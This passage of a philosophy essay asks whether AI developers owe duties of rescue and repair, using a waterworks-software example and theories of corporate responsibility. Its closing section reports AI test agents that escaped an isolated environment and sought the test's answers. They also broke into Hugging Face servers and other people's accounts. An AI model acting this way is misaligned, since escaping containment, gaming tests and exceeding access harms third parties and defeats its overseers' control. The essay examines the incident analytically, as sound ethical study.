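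One reason they give for this division of labour is that institutions can make up for individuals' limited knowledge, bias and lack of specialist skills. A business owner does not have to work out the social value of everything she sells, because market prices partly reflect it. A defence lawyer may do her best for a client she knows to be guilty, because trials arguably go better when each side argues its own case.

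Institutions also settle what individuals have to do when morality alone does not. Several combinations of property law, welfare and schooling might be equally good, but a society has to choose one. Once enough people are vaccinated to stop a disease from spreading, one more vaccination makes no real difference, so everyone has a motive to leave vaccination to others. Public rules can specify who must contribute and penalise those who do not.

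Miklós and Tanyi judge acts by their consequences, but they deny that people should calculate those consequences every time they act. They say the same of most decisions by public officials, who would otherwise have too much information to process and would abandon agreed plans whenever a better option came up.

This theory gives only limited support to a duty for AI developers. Miklós and Tanyi use "institutions" to mean public systems of rules, such as legal systems and markets, and their division of labour lets firms pursue their own interests within those rules. A developer could reply to the towns that its job is to compete lawfully and that protecting waterworks is the state's job. But that reply depends on the state having adequate rules, and in this case no rule requires anyone to warn the towns.

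Murphy (1998), in *Institutions and the Demands of Justice*, objects to views of this kind, mainly John Rawls's theory that principles of justice apply to the basic institutions of society. Murphy accepts that it is practical to rely mostly on institutions, but he thinks the same fundamental principles govern institutions and personal conduct. If an engineer can protect more people by acting herself than by campaigning for a better security agency, it would be perverse to require only the campaign. Berkey (2012), in *Against Moderate Morality*, likewise argues that we cannot limit what individuals owe by saying that justice is a matter for institutions or that one person's contribution is too small to matter.

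Tanyi replies that individuals often cannot work out alone what a moral principle requires, and that sometimes there is no definite answer until an institution chooses one. This reply works well for taxes or property rights but poorly for an engineer who has found a flaw and knows whom to contact.

### From "no individual can" to "some institution must"

The argument from inability also needs the premise that some organisation can do what no individual can. Suppose the only organisation with the right expertise employs thirty engineers, who together can give 6,000 hours in the month, so it cannot finish the repair either. By the maxim that exempted the individuals, the organisation has no duty to finish it, however strong the townspeople's claim. Step 4, that somebody must have the duty, is then false.

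Miklós and Tanyi discuss this difficulty on a larger scale, because global problems often have no global institution to deal with them. They note some exceptions, such as the World Health Organization, which can help states act together against drug-resistant tuberculosis when each would rather leave the cost to others. Where no such institution exists, they favour gradual reform over a world government. Bill Wringe's *Global Collective Obligations, Just International Institutions* argues that people's rights to basic necessities place an obligation on all of us together, which in turn gives individuals a duty to support certain institutions. Perhaps people also have a duty to form a group that can do the job. But these are still duties of individuals, and towns that need help within a month may not be able to wait for a new institution.

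Even where capable institutions exist, the three arguments do not establish which one must act. The developer might have enough engineers for the repair, but so might a national security agency or the firm that sold the towns their software. To show that the developer in particular must act, we need a further fact about it, such as that it built the dangerous model or that it alone knows of the flaw.

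The arguments also apply to fewer tasks than their defenders sometimes suggest. They are strong for the repair but very weak for the warning, because one engineer can make a phone call and knows whom to call. She would lose almost nothing by doing so, unless her employer punished her for it. If we say only that warnings are the company's responsibility, we excuse her from something she could easily do.

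Even if an organisation takes on the repair, fifty people still have to do the work. Collins and Lawford-Smith consider someone who has already given as much to charity as she can be morally required to give, and whose church or state then asks her for more to fulfil a duty of its own. They deny that groups' duties should always come second to those of individuals, because a group's duty will sometimes be far more urgent than, say, a member's promise to meet a friend for lunch.

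### Whether a duty can ask too much of an organisation

The argument from cost favours organisations only if they cannot make the same complaint about cost themselves. Collins argues that they cannot, starting from three cases that seem to show otherwise. Singer's art gallery seems to have no duty to give some of its proceeds to the poor. A small petrol station has thin margins and would find a new industry expensive to enter, and we usually expect regulators, consumers and voters to bring about the change to clean energy. A state might have a duty to give the vote to foreigners whom its laws affect, but doing so could weaken its citizens' sense of political community. In each case, the demand seems excessive. Collins asks whether the complaint ever belongs to the group itself, over and above the complaints of the people in it.

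She first considers the proposal that a duty is too demanding for a group if and only if it is too demanding for at least one member. Against this, she imagines an organisation whose only goal is justice and which leaves its members no time for leisure. This may be too demanding for them, but the organisation loses nothing it values. Conversely, all Swedes might stop caring whether foreigners could vote in Sweden, while Sweden itself still aimed to preserve its political community. Giving foreigners the vote would then frustrate the country's aim without being too demanding for any of its citizens.

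One could reply that the exhausted campaigners belong to the organisation, so their exhaustion is a burden on it. Collins answers that when campaigners want an evening off, they want it as private individuals, and their private lives are outside the organisation. She accepts that harm to those private lives can cancel the organisation's duty, but only in the way that your suffering might release me from a promise to a friend without making the promise too demanding for me. This division may seem artificial, but it makes little practical difference, because the exhaustion counts against the duty either way.

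Collins also argues against the proposal that a duty is too demanding for a group if it frustrates one of the group's "permissible deep preferences". A deep preference is one that the group has held for a long time, that supports many of its other preferences, and that it considers among its most important. It is permissible if nothing is morally wrong with it apart from the question of cost. A gallery's preference for showing art might qualify. In their earlier article, Collins and Lawford-Smith held that morality cannot override the central ends of a well-functioning agent, whether a person or a group. By 2020, Collins had come to think that the arguments for protecting a person's deep preferences do not apply to groups.

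She examines three of these arguments. Garrett Cullity reasons that if I ought to help you find a long-lost friend, it must be permissible for you to look for the friend, and so for me to pursue similar projects of my own. But we do not generally think companies must help one another with their projects. Laws that require technology firms to share code are meant to benefit the economy. Murphy's appeal to fairness does not help either, because treating all oil companies fairly might require them all to leave the oil business.

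The remaining argument comes from Scheffler and the British philosopher Bernard Williams, who thought that our deepest projects give us reasons to go on living. Some philosophers reply that such projects matter only to conscious beings. Collins relies instead on where a group's projects come from. Founders impose a decision procedure on a company from outside, and the company forms its projects through that procedure. Parents strongly influence a child, but they cannot install a procedure that produces the child's convictions.

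The remaining consideration is that a group's rules and basic purposes can make some actions impossible for it, at least for a time. A basketball team that decides by consensus cannot have a duty to knit blankets tonight, although it could eventually agree to become a knitting circle. Most large organisations can eventually change both their rules and their purposes. Collins therefore thinks that the gallery, the petrol station and the state seem to have a complaint mainly because we look only at what they can do now. Any complaint they still have is probably about burdens on people.

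On this account, long-term duties are very demanding for organisations, but emergency duties may not be. Suppose the developer's rules require a three-month budget process before it can move fifty engineers to the waterworks. It then has no duty to complete the repair this month, but it can have a duty to start changing its rules now so that it can respond faster next time.

Collins reports a related view from Berkey, who argues that we cannot add up the members' complaints to make a complaint for the group, because groups have no experiences. Collins's own argument does not depend on whether groups are conscious.

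It does depend on Collins's claim about origins, probably the weakest part of her case. After fifty years, a company may have rewritten all its founders' rules, while someone raised in a strict sect may live by convictions that other people chose. Collins also relies on organisations being able to change themselves when she says that the oil company ExxonMobil could move entirely to sustainable energy. If a company can revise its purposes so thoroughly, it is hard to see why those purposes are less its own than a person's are.

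It is also difficult to decide how to describe a company's purpose. Collins suggests that ExxonMobil's long-term purpose is supplying energy, not selling oil, and cites its ventures into biofuels, wind and solar power. An AI developer's purpose could similarly be described as building ever more capable models or as providing useful software. On the first description, the developer might not remain the same company if it stopped building more powerful models, while on the second it could stop quite easily. We need a way to choose between these descriptions that does not depend on what we already think the company ought to do.

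Collins also mentions that if the petrol station closed, another would soon replace it, but her explanation of the case does not rely on this. A developer might similarly doubt that holding back a dangerous model would protect anyone if its rivals are about to match it. It can raise this doubt even though it is able to hold the model back, and even if it has no right to complain about the cost.

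## When the ability to help creates a duty to help

The developer's ability to help more effectively than anyone else might single it out. To see how much this ability can establish on its own, suppose that the flaw in the towns' control software is twenty years old and common knowledge, and that the developer's models do not make an attack easier. Its newest model, however, is unusually good at repairing old code, so the company could fix the software in a week, while any other organisation would need months. The developer did not create the danger and is not hiding anything about it, so its only connection with the towns is that it can help them.

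According to the capacity principle, whoever is best able to prevent a harm has, for that reason, a duty to prevent it. If a child is drowning off a beach, for example, we naturally expect the strongest swimmer to go in. We can apply the principle without first deciding whose fault it is that the child is in the water.

### Effectiveness and cost

David Miller thinks "capacity" mixes up two things, how effective a rescuer would be and how great a burden the rescue would place on them. *The Capacity to Aid* (Ballivian, 2019) quotes his example of a strong swimmer who is also fearful, so the rescue would distress him badly. If he is only slightly stronger than the next strongest swimmer, it isn't obvious that he should go. Miller concludes that we have to weigh effectiveness against burden before we can say who has the greatest capacity.

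Ballivian replies that capacity is just ability and opportunity, so fear reduces it only if the swimmer would freeze in the water. He imagines two equally good rescuers, one in a swimsuit and one in work clothes that the water will ruin, and thinks they have equally strong obligations. That seems right if each is the only rescuer there. But when both are there and only one needs to go, most of us would expect the one in the swimsuit to do it.

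Companies can face the same choice. Suppose one developer could repair the waterworks in a week but would lose $50 million by delaying a product, while another would need two weeks and lose $1 million. The slower company is the better choice if nobody expects an attack for a month, but the faster one probably is if attackers are already probing the system. Which company is "best able" to help therefore depends on how urgent the danger is.

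### Karp's objections

In *Responsibility for Human Rights* (2014), the political theorist David Karp concludes that companies are not responsible for protecting people's rights just because they are able to, partly because of the costs. Some are what he calls brute costs, such as lost money or danger to staff. Others are agential costs, which fall on an agent's freedom to pursue its own ends and roles. A developer might easily afford to send its best engineers wherever they would do the most good. But if it always had to do so, fixing public problems would in effect become its main role, and training models would come second.

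Collins would reply that this is no loss to the company itself, only to the people who work for it or own it. Even so, rescuing a drowning child is over within minutes, while the need for protection in general continues. After the waterworks, there will be hospitals and power stations with old software. If each repair takes 1 per cent of the developer's yearly budget, the first is easy, but a hundred would take the whole budget, and there is no obvious point at which the company may stop.

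Karp also discusses two errors in assigning responsibility. An agent-centred error gives responsibility to someone who should not have it. A victim-centred error fails to give it to someone who should, which harms the victims. As with false positives and false negatives in a medical test, a rule that reduces one error will often increase the other. Criminal courts try especially hard to avoid agent-centred errors, because convicting an innocent person is so bad. In the waterworks case, a victim-centred error looks worse, because the developer loses a week's work if we wrongly tell it to make the repair, but several towns may lose their water if we wrongly excuse it.

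This matters because Karp complains that capacity does not tell us what kind of responsibility we are assigning. It might be a responsibility to protect people's rights, but it might also be criminal or civil liability. I think this is less of a problem if we say explicitly that we mean a duty to make the repair, and that blame is a separate matter. The objection about cost is stronger. It does not show that ability counts for nothing, but it does show that a duty based on ability needs a limit. (His own alternative is to ask how public a role the company has taken on.)

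In *Beyond a Corporate Responsibility to Respect?*, the legal scholar David Bilchitz (2026) thinks that a company's ability to help realise people's rights gives it a prima facie obligation to do so, meaning one that other considerations can outweigh. The more the company can do, the stronger the obligation. But he accepts that capacity alone never determines what the company must finally do.

### Miller's other grounds

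Miller also treats capacity as only one consideration among several in assigning remedial responsibility, the responsibility to put a bad situation right. He insists that somebody must have this responsibility because he finds it "morally intolerable" to let suffering continue when someone could relieve it (quoted in Brooks 2011, *Rethinking Remedial Responsibilities*). He therefore looks for whatever connects a possible helper to the people in need.

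Collins (2016), in *Distributing states duties*, defines six such connections. An agent may have contributed causally to the situation, or the situation may be the outcome of its choices even if it did nothing blameworthy. It may be to blame. It may be especially capable of putting things right, it may benefit from the situation, or it may belong to some community with the victims. In the waterworks case, the connections might look like this:

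| | Developer | Firm that sold the software | National security agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributed causally | No | Yes | No |
| Situation results from its choices | No | Yes | No |
| To blame | No | Perhaps | No |
| Especially capable | Yes | No | No |
| Benefits from the situation | No | Perhaps | No |
| Shares a community with the towns | No | No | Yes |

According to Dzah's thesis on the theory, Miller wants us to give the six factors equal weight and consider them together. But an agent that cannot make the repair has no duty to make it, however many other connections it has. We therefore cannot just count the entries in each column, because that would assign the duty to the software firm even if it had gone bankrupt and had no engineers left.

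In *Cosmopolitanism and Distributing Responsibilities*, Brooks raises the opposite worry that, on Miller's theory, states that caused suffering and are to blame for it may not have to remedy it. A firm that sold carelessly made software might similarly welcome a more capable company fixing the damage. We can partly avoid this by having the developer make the repair now and the software firm pay for it later. In his 2011 article, Brooks proposes a two-tier version of Miller's procedure.

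Few people base a demanding duty on capacity alone. *Economic Misery, Ecological Unsustainability, and the Remedial Responsibility of the Global Affluent* (2024), which builds on Miller, argues that rich people must tackle global poverty both because they are able to and because they have a special relationship to the problem. Our developer has no such relationship. If it has a duty, that is because the need is urgent and its help is unusually effective, so we should expect the duty to weaken as the need becomes less urgent or the help less effective.

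### The AIDS drugs and river blindness

Philosophers of business have mostly argued about this question using the example of drug companies. In 1996, scientists announced that a combination of three drugs could treat HIV. A year's treatment cost about $10,000 in the United States, which few patients in sub-Saharan Africa could pay. *The All‑Stakeholders‑Considered Case for Corporate Beneficence* (De los Reyes, 2022) reports that 2.4 million people in the region died of the disease in 2004, while at most a million were receiving the drugs. Merck, Glaxo-Wellcome and several other companies each owned at least one of the drugs needed.

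Critics of these companies were relying on more than the capacity principle. The companies had not infected anybody, but their patents gave them the power to stop other people from making the drug. The industry even took South Africa's president, Nelson Mandela, to court before dropping the case. Someone who stands beside a pond and prevents others from wading in is doing more than failing to help. The AIDS case is therefore a weaker precedent than it seems for a developer that merely has the best model and leaves everyone else free to repair the waterworks.

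Merck's treatment of river blindness is a closer parallel. In 1987, the company began giving away its drug for the disease, a parasitic infection that can blind people (Friedland, *Sustainability, Public Health, and the Corporate Duty to Assist*, 2015). The patients were too poor to buy it, and Merck promised to supply it for as long as they needed it. This shows that a company can take on an open-ended need and stay in business, but it doesn't show that Merck had a duty to do so. Many people admire the donation as generosity, which suggests that they think Merck could have refused without doing wrong.

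### Dunfee's minimum

The American business ethicist Thomas Dunfee (2006) argued that companies may normally decide for themselves which social problems, if any, to take up. But he held that a firm with a "unique competency" to rescue the victims of a catastrophe must make its best efforts to help them and devote substantial resources to doing so. He applied this argument to the global drug companies and AIDS.

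De los Reyes defines a catastrophe as a situation in which hundreds of thousands of people are already suffering severe injury, deprivation or death. A firm's competency counts as unique if no other firm has a greater one. This is looser than the usual sense of "unique", because two equally capable firms would both qualify.

Dunfee then sets a minimum that the firm must spend. If we call the firm's social investment last year *L*, its five-year trend *T*, the average for its industry *I* and the average for its country *N*, the minimum is

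*M* = max(*L*, *T*, *I*, *N*),

the largest of the four. A firm in serious financial trouble may spend less, and it may continue other social projects that have an equally compelling rationale.

Take a drug company whose giving has risen by $10 million a year, from $50 million to $90 million, so that the trend points to $100 million next year. Compare it with an AI developer that is three years old, has revenue of $10 billion, and has given away $1 million each year. With invented averages, the figures in millions of dollars are:

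| | Drug company | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Last year (*L*) | 90 | 1 |
| Five-year trend (*T*) | 100 | 1 |
| Industry average (*I*) | 65 | 3 |
| National average (*N*) | 12 | 12 |
| Minimum (*M*) | 100 | 12 |

(In the wording that de los Reyes quotes, the second item is a five-year average instead of a trend. The drug company's average is $70 million, so its minimum would be last year's $90 million.)

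The developer's minimum is 0.12 per cent of its revenue. It would still be $12 million if its model became ten times better at rescuing people, because the formula doesn't measure what the firm can do. A firm has the duty because of its capability, but the size of its minimum depends on its habits of giving. For an old drug company the two may roughly match, but a young AI company can become extremely capable before it has any habits of giving, and it could keep its minimum low by never starting to give.

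The choice of units also matters. If we read the averages as shares of profit instead of sums of money, a developer that makes no profit has a minimum close to zero. It might also plead financial trouble. But Dunfee's example of such trouble, according to de los Reyes, is Merck's legal liability over its painkiller Vioxx. A company that loses money because it chose to buy more computers is in a rather different position.

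De los Reyes also points out that Dunfee's reason for the duty does not justify using industry and national averages. Dunfee argues that a firm which already runs social programmes has voluntarily accepted a social role, at least within the limits of what it has done before, so shareholders can hardly complain if it redirects money it was going to give away anyway. The averages instead require a firm to spend what it *should* be able to afford, and Dunfee never properly explains why. This matters for the young developer, which has accepted almost no social role. The argument from its past choices supports a minimum of about $1 million, and anything above that rests on the averages.

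I also doubt that a sum of money is the right thing to require. The Dutch philosopher Wim Dubbink, whom de los Reyes quotes, objects that the minimum resembles a voluntary tax. A bystander at a pond has to decide what to do here and now, and sending a percentage of her income somewhere would not settle that. If paying is all that matters, there is no reason to ask only the uniquely capable firms to pay. This seems right to me. The towns could get $12 million from many sources, but they need the developer's model and people who know how to use it. However, Dunfee requires "best efforts" in addition to the minimum.

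Finally, the rule applies only once people are suffering in very large numbers. Before an attack, nobody in the towns has been hurt, so the rule requires nothing. That makes some sense for an epidemic, where a company supplies drugs to people who are already ill. For a software flaw, it would mean waiting until after an attack, when helping is harder.

### Rescue, fairness and being well placed

Nien-hê Hsieh, then a professor of legal studies at the Wharton business school, relied on a principle that applies earlier. In a talk reported by the school's magazine, Knowledge at Wharton, he cited the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version: if you can prevent something very bad, or relieve someone's dire plight, by making a slight or even moderate sacrifice, it would be wrong not to. Hsieh used it to defend what some drug companies were already doing about AIDS. Pfizer was donating an antifungal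 drug in countries where at least 1 per cent of people had HIV. Merck had committed $50 million to a programme in Botswana and was donating two of its drugs. In each case the need was urgent, the company was well placed to meet it, and the sacrifice was moderate.

Hsieh thought managers should put some urgent claims first, rather than balance the claims of everyone affected by the company, as managers often say they must. Once the company has met an urgent claim, it can return to its ordinary business, and because the principle never requires more than a moderate sacrifice, it can keep operating as a company. This is a fairly good answer to Karp's worry about agential costs, provided that we know what the limit applies to. One member of the audience asked whether rescue is cumulative. If each rescue may cost up to 1 per cent of the budget, a hundred rescues could use up all of it, as with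 the hundred repairs. If all rescues together may cost, say, 3 per cent in a year, the company can stop after three, but it will then have to leave a fourth group in danger that it could easily have helped. I don't see how a company could avoid some limit on the total, but the rescue principle doesn't determine where to set it.

Hsieh had another principle for cases that are not emergencies. If some parties to an exchange fall below a minimum level of well-being, those far above it should help them get closer to it. Ikea, for example, bought carpets from a poor region of India and worked with UNICEF, the UN children's agency, to set up more than 100 schools there to bring children into the ordinary school system. An AI developer might owe something similar to poorly paid people who label its training data. But the principle covers only people the company trades with, and the townspeople in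 our example have never dealt with the developer, so only the rescue principle is left for strangers like them.

The philosopher Julian Friedland extends the duty to rescue beyond emergencies. He holds that a company's duty to assist is proportional to how uniquely it is placed to assist effectively without undue risk to itself. The duty arises when an overwhelming scientific consensus confirms a public crisis, the company is uniquely placed to intervene, and the burden on it is marginal. His argument does not require companies to be moral agents, because he is willing to place the duty on the executives who run them.

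Friedland's main example is the American retailer Walmart, which from 2007 pushed its suppliers and customers towards energy-saving light bulbs. In 2011, an ordinary bulb cost $1.20 and a fluorescent one $4.22, but the fluorescent bulb lasted about ten times as long. Each fluorescent bulb Walmart sold therefore replaced about $12 worth of ordinary bulbs, and the company gave up nearly $8 in sales. Friedland thinks Walmart was morally obliged to do something like this because it was large enough to change the whole market and the loss was small.

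This account fits the developer better than Dunfee's formula does, since the duty grows with what the company can do. Its requirement of scientific consensus is reasonable for climate change, where a company should not reorganise its business around a fringe theory, and is easy to meet in our waterworks example because the flaw is old. But if a developer found a new danger in its own laboratory, there would be no consensus, because nobody outside would have seen the evidence. It seems wrong to say that the company has no duty until other scientists agree.

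Other writers doubt that a duty to do good can ever require a particular act from a company. De los Reyes finds that most business ethicists who follow Kant think a company must take other people's good seriously but may always choose when and how to promote it. Dubbink says that after proper consideration, it is never wrong to let something else decide. If so, the developer could consider the towns carefully and then do nothing. This view is hard to accept when applied to a person at a pond, and some Kantians make an exception for easy rescues.

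De los Reyes tries to narrow this freedom by arguing that when a company could save lives that others cannot, and can afford to do so with everyone's interests considered, managers committed to the good of others would betray that commitment by refusing. This is a persuasive account of what might move a conscientious executive. But it applies only to managers who already have that commitment, so a stranger could not use it to demand anything from a developer whose executives do not.

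### Whether some companies are in the business of saving lives

In *Who's in the Business of Saving Lives?*, Pepe Lee Chang (2006) argues that nobody has shown why drug companies should have duties that other companies lack. She allows that there may be a duty to save lives, but objects that we assign it selectively. Moral theories normally apply the same duties to everybody, which she calls a symmetry property. If being able to save lives with little effort creates a duty, then McDonald's, Nike and Coca-Cola must have it too, since they could easily save lives with their profits.

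She goes through the differences people usually cite between drug companies and other companies. Drug companies make life-saving products, but so do McDonald's in a famine and Coca-Cola in a drought. They benefit from publicly funded research, but so do computer companies, and they would owe something only to the public that paid for it. They make unusually large profits, but another industry may overtake them next year, and they could meet a duty based on profit alone by giving to starving artists. People also say that poor countries might one day stop respecting the companies' patents, which gives the companies a reason to care about them. But poor countries would have the same grievance against any successful company that let people die.

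The most interesting proposal is that drug companies can save lives just by sharing their knowledge. The poor would not have bought the drugs anyway, so the company loses nothing by letting them make their own. Chang answers that agricultural and software companies also hold patents that could save lives. For an AI developer, though, sharing usually has drawbacks. If it published its model for the towns to use, its paying customers could use it for free, and so could people who wanted to attack the towns. It would have to lend its engineers or give supervised access instead, and both cost money.

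Chang is right that "life-saving" does not describe a fixed class of companies, but this does not necessarily undermine the capacity principle. The principle that whoever alone can save someone with little sacrifice must do so applies to everyone equally, but it requires different things of different people. If only one person on a beach can swim, only that person has to swim out. In a drought, the principle may well require Coca-Cola to help. Chang herself says that the duty to care for one's children applies to everyone, even though it requires nothing of people without children.

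She considers a company that is the only producer of something people need, and argues that others still have responsibilities, since governments could buy the product and distribute it. That is true, but it shows only that the producer isn't the only one with a duty. Coca-Cola could pay for the waterworks to be repaired, but it couldn't do the repairs. The developer may therefore have a duty to do the work, while richer companies, or the towns' own government, have a duty to help pay for it.

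Bilchitz instead bases the duty on a company's "specific function". His example is Roche, which makes the breast cancer drug Herceptin. In 2017, a year's treatment cost about 500,000 rand (about $40,000) in South Africa's private sector, and the public health system had only 500 treatment places. Bilchitz thinks Roche has greater duties because its owners chose to work in a field where people's lives are at stake and because its patent made it the only producer. A company with no such function has only the more limited obligations that all companies share.

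To decide what a company ultimately owes, he proposes seven questions: how badly people need help, what would meet the need, how much the state can do, whether the company has a relevant function, what companies in general could contribute, which option helps most without costing the company too much, and whether that option's benefits justify its cost. He concludes that Roche should sell the drug at a reduced price but need not give it away. Giving it away would weaken the incentive to develop new drugs, and he thinks a company's obligations should not generally make it run at a loss.

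Much of this carries over to the waterworks. The need is urgent, the state would take too long, and the developer could charge the towns for the cost of the repair. It is harder to say what an AI developer's function is. Roche makes medicines, so we know roughly which needs fall within its sphere. An AI developer makes a general-purpose product that may be useful for repairing waterworks, diagnosing illnesses and teaching children. If all of these belong to its function, its special obligations extend to nearly everything, which is what Bilchitz wanted to avoid. If none does, it owes strangers no more than a furniture maker of the same size. It is probably better to look at what the company has built and tested its models to do. A developer that sells a tool for securing software has entered that field much as Roche entered medicine.

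### When rivals are months behind

A patent can keep a drug company's competency unique for years, but an AI developer's lead over its rivals may last only months. Suppose a second developer will have an equally good model in four months. Whether the leader's competency counts as unique then depends on when the harm will come. If the towns expect an attack within weeks, the leader is the only company that can help in time. If the danger is that the software will slowly decay over five years, a four-month lead gives little reason to single out the leader.

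Whether a developer is uniquely able to help also depends on the task. The company with the best model overall may not have the best one for repairing control software, and a weaker model used by engineers who understand waterworks may do better than a stronger one used without them. A developer's place in general rankings therefore doesn't determine whether it has a duty to help.

Dunfee's definition works badly when the lead changes hands. The leader has the special duty as long as no other firm has a greater competency. If a rival draws level, both have it. If the rival then moves slightly ahead, the first company no longer has a unique competency and its duty lapses, even if it is halfway through a repair. A company that is almost as good as the leader never has the duty at all. It would be strange to excuse the second-best swimmer on a beach from helping when two children are drowning.

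Bilchitz's approach avoids this because he thinks companies that can all help should share the burden according to their capacity. Suppose 100 towns need repairs this month, and three developers could repair 60, 40 and 20 of them. Their combined capacity is 120, so their proportional shares would be 50, about 33 and about 17, which is less than each would have to do alone. Someone has to assign the towns, however, or two teams may turn up at the same one. Bilchitz would normally give this job to the state, but if the state cannot do it, he thinks the companies must set up a coordinating body themselves.

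If the smallest developer refuses, the other two can still repair all 100 towns, but only by working at full capacity. As with the engineers, Murphy would let them stop at their original shares, leaving 17 towns unprotected, while Singer would have them repair those towns too. Friedland's account could support either answer, because "uniquely placed" might refer to the companies that *could* help or to those that *will*. On the first reading, each company's duty shrinks as the number of capable developers grows, even if none of them acts. On the second, a company's duty grows whenever a rival doesn't do its share.

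The second reading is unfair to the willing companies, but it is the better guide to what they should do this month. Afterwards, they may have a claim to recover part of the cost from the company that refused.

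## Dangers that the developer itself creates

Suppose that nobody could break into the towns' control software until the developer released a model that found a way in. Unlike a company that merely has the best repair tool, this developer cannot say that the danger existed before it became involved. Even people who doubt that companies must help strangers usually think that this developer has to do something, whether or not a rival could do it more cheaply.

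### Rescuing someone you have endangered

In Singer's pond example, someone walking past sees a child fall in and should wade in to save the child. A man who accidentally knocked the child in while running for a bus should do the same, but if he does nothing, he will have killed the child, whereas the walker will have let the child die. Rescue is the only way left for him to avoid harming someone, so his duty is as strict as a duty not to harm. He must probably also accept a greater sacrifice. We would be much less hesitant to tell him that he has to risk a broken leg than to tell the walker the same.

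Like the driver in Collins's example, the runner is not to blame. A developer could therefore have this stronger duty even if it tested its model carefully and nobody could have foreseen the problem.

English and American courts seldom require anyone to rescue a stranger, but they make an exception for someone who created the danger. In the English case *R v Miller* (1983), a squatter fell asleep holding a lit cigarette, woke to find his mattress smouldering, did nothing about it and moved to another room. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson because, although he had started the fire by accident, once he knew about it he had to take the steps open to him, such as calling the fire brigade. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential American summary of case law, has a comparable rule for civil cases. Someone whose act turns out to have created an unreasonable risk of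 physical harm must take reasonable care to prevent the harm, even if they could not have foreseen the risk when they acted.

In *Miller* the duty began when the man noticed the fire. Under the American rule it begins when a person realises, or should realise, what they have done. The difference matters for AI developers because, if only actual knowledge counted, a developer that checked its models less would notice fewer dangers and so have fewer duties.

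This basis for a duty is also more stable than the capacity principle, under which a company's duty could lapse when a rival became more capable. The runner must still act if a better swimmer arrives, though he may do so by asking her to go in. Similarly, a developer that cannot repair the waterworks itself may have to pay somebody who can.

### Imposing risk without consent

A developer that tests whether a model can break into computers exposes people to a chance of harm, usually without knowing whether any will occur. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that everyone has a prima facie right not to be exposed to risks by others. Taken strictly, this right would forbid driving, since every driver endangers pedestrians who have not agreed to it. Hansson therefore allows the right to be overridden when the exposure is part of a fair social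 system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Pedestrians, for example, also benefit from traffic when they take buses and receive deliveries.

A developer could argue that its tests belong to such a system, because they show which safeguards a model needs before millions of people use it. This justifies testing in general fairly well, but it is a poor defence of leaving out a precaution that would have made the tests safer, since strangers gain nothing from that. The system is also rather one-sided. Drivers endanger one another, but the townspeople do not endanger the developer and have no say in how it runs its tests.

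Small risks also add up. If each test has a 1 in 1,000 chance of damaging an outsider's systems, any single test may look acceptable. But a company that runs 500 independent tests a year has about a 39 per cent chance of causing such damage at least once. It therefore has to justify the combined risk of its testing programme, and showing that each test is low-risk is not enough.

### When other people misuse the model

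If criminals use the developer's model to attack a waterworks, the developer can say that the criminals created the danger. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré explained this reasoning in *Causation in the Law* (1959). When someone freely and deliberately does harm, we normally treat that person as the cause, not those who acted earlier. A shop that sells a kitchen knife has not caused a stabbing. Hart and Honoré allowed exceptions for people who should have guarded against giving others an opportunity to do harm. In a 1948 English case, a decorator left his customer's front door unlocked while he went out to buy wallpaper. A thief walked in, and the court made the decorator pay for the stolen jewellery. However, the decorator had a contract with the householder, which the developer does not have with the people the waterworks serves.

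It may be better to ask how much danger the company has added. Suppose each of 100 towns has a 2 per cent chance of a successful attack in any year, and the release of the model raises this to 5 per cent. We should then expect five attacks a year instead of two. The attackers are fully to blame for all five, and nobody may ever know which would have happened anyway, but the release has still added three. If other tools are nearly as good and the chance rises only to 2.1 per cent, the release adds about one attack in ten years, and the developer is much more like the knife shop.

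The developer might reply that its model also helps towns repair their software, reducing the total danger. That would be a strong reason to release it. But the towns that can afford the repairs may not be the ones that get attacked. Just as saving two lives does not entitle a driver to run someone over, a company cannot simply offset one town's loss with another's gain.

A developer's duties also depend on how much control it keeps after release. Unlike a shop that has sold a knife, a developer that runs a model on its own computers can cut off a customer, including one whose behaviour it has already flagged. A developer that publishes its model for anyone to download cannot do this, so it has to take more care before release.

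These arguments about intervening criminals don't apply when a developer's own AI agents cause harm during its own tests. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser. If such systems cannot bear responsibility, as most philosophers think, no other responsible party comes between the developer and the harm. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported cases in which their agents caused harm during tests.

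### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and data. On 16 July 2026, it announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure over a weekend. The company had stopped the attack but did not know who was behind it.

Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the attackers were its own models. It had been testing them without the safeguards it uses for released models, to measure the limits of their hacking ability. The agents escaped from an environment that was supposed to be isolated and went looking for the answers to the test. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, found that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days.

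According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained passwords and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face had to rebuild the affected machines, replace its credentials and bring in outside investigators. It found no sign that anyone had tampered with the public models on its site, but advised its users to replace their access tokens as a precaution. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack records with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a victim from an attacker. It then switched to a model that it could run itself.

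Hugging Face had some ties to OpenAI, since its chief executive thanked OpenAI for working with it "on this and other topics". Hugging Face's users are better examples of third parties, as are the owners of four accounts on other online services. The agents got into those accounts using passwords that someone had left exposed. OpenAI said that the agents used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read the contents of the other two. The agents also took control of part of an application that somebody was running on Modal, a cloud computing service.

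OpenAI acted quickly once it understood what had happened. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) dates the company's first security alert to 19 July. OpenAI began stopping the tests that day, identified the connection with Hugging Face on 20 July, and had told Hugging Face and the public by 21 July. It then locked away the model mainly responsible, delayed some of its most advanced training, helped with the investigation, and gave Hugging Face access to models with fewer restrictions on security work. If OpenAI's duty began only when it noticed the danger, as in *Miller*, it met that duty fairly well.

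OpenAI did less well if the duty began when it should have noticed the danger. According to the same account, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission in late May. On 5 July OpenAI opened a security incident after the agents had overloaded an internal service, but the people in charge did not know how significant the earlier observations were. They repaired the service and restarted the tests, and the attack on Hugging Face began within days. This closely resembles the case of the developer whose two teams never connect their reports. Perhaps no individual at OpenAI did anything seriously wrong, but the company had the information it needed.

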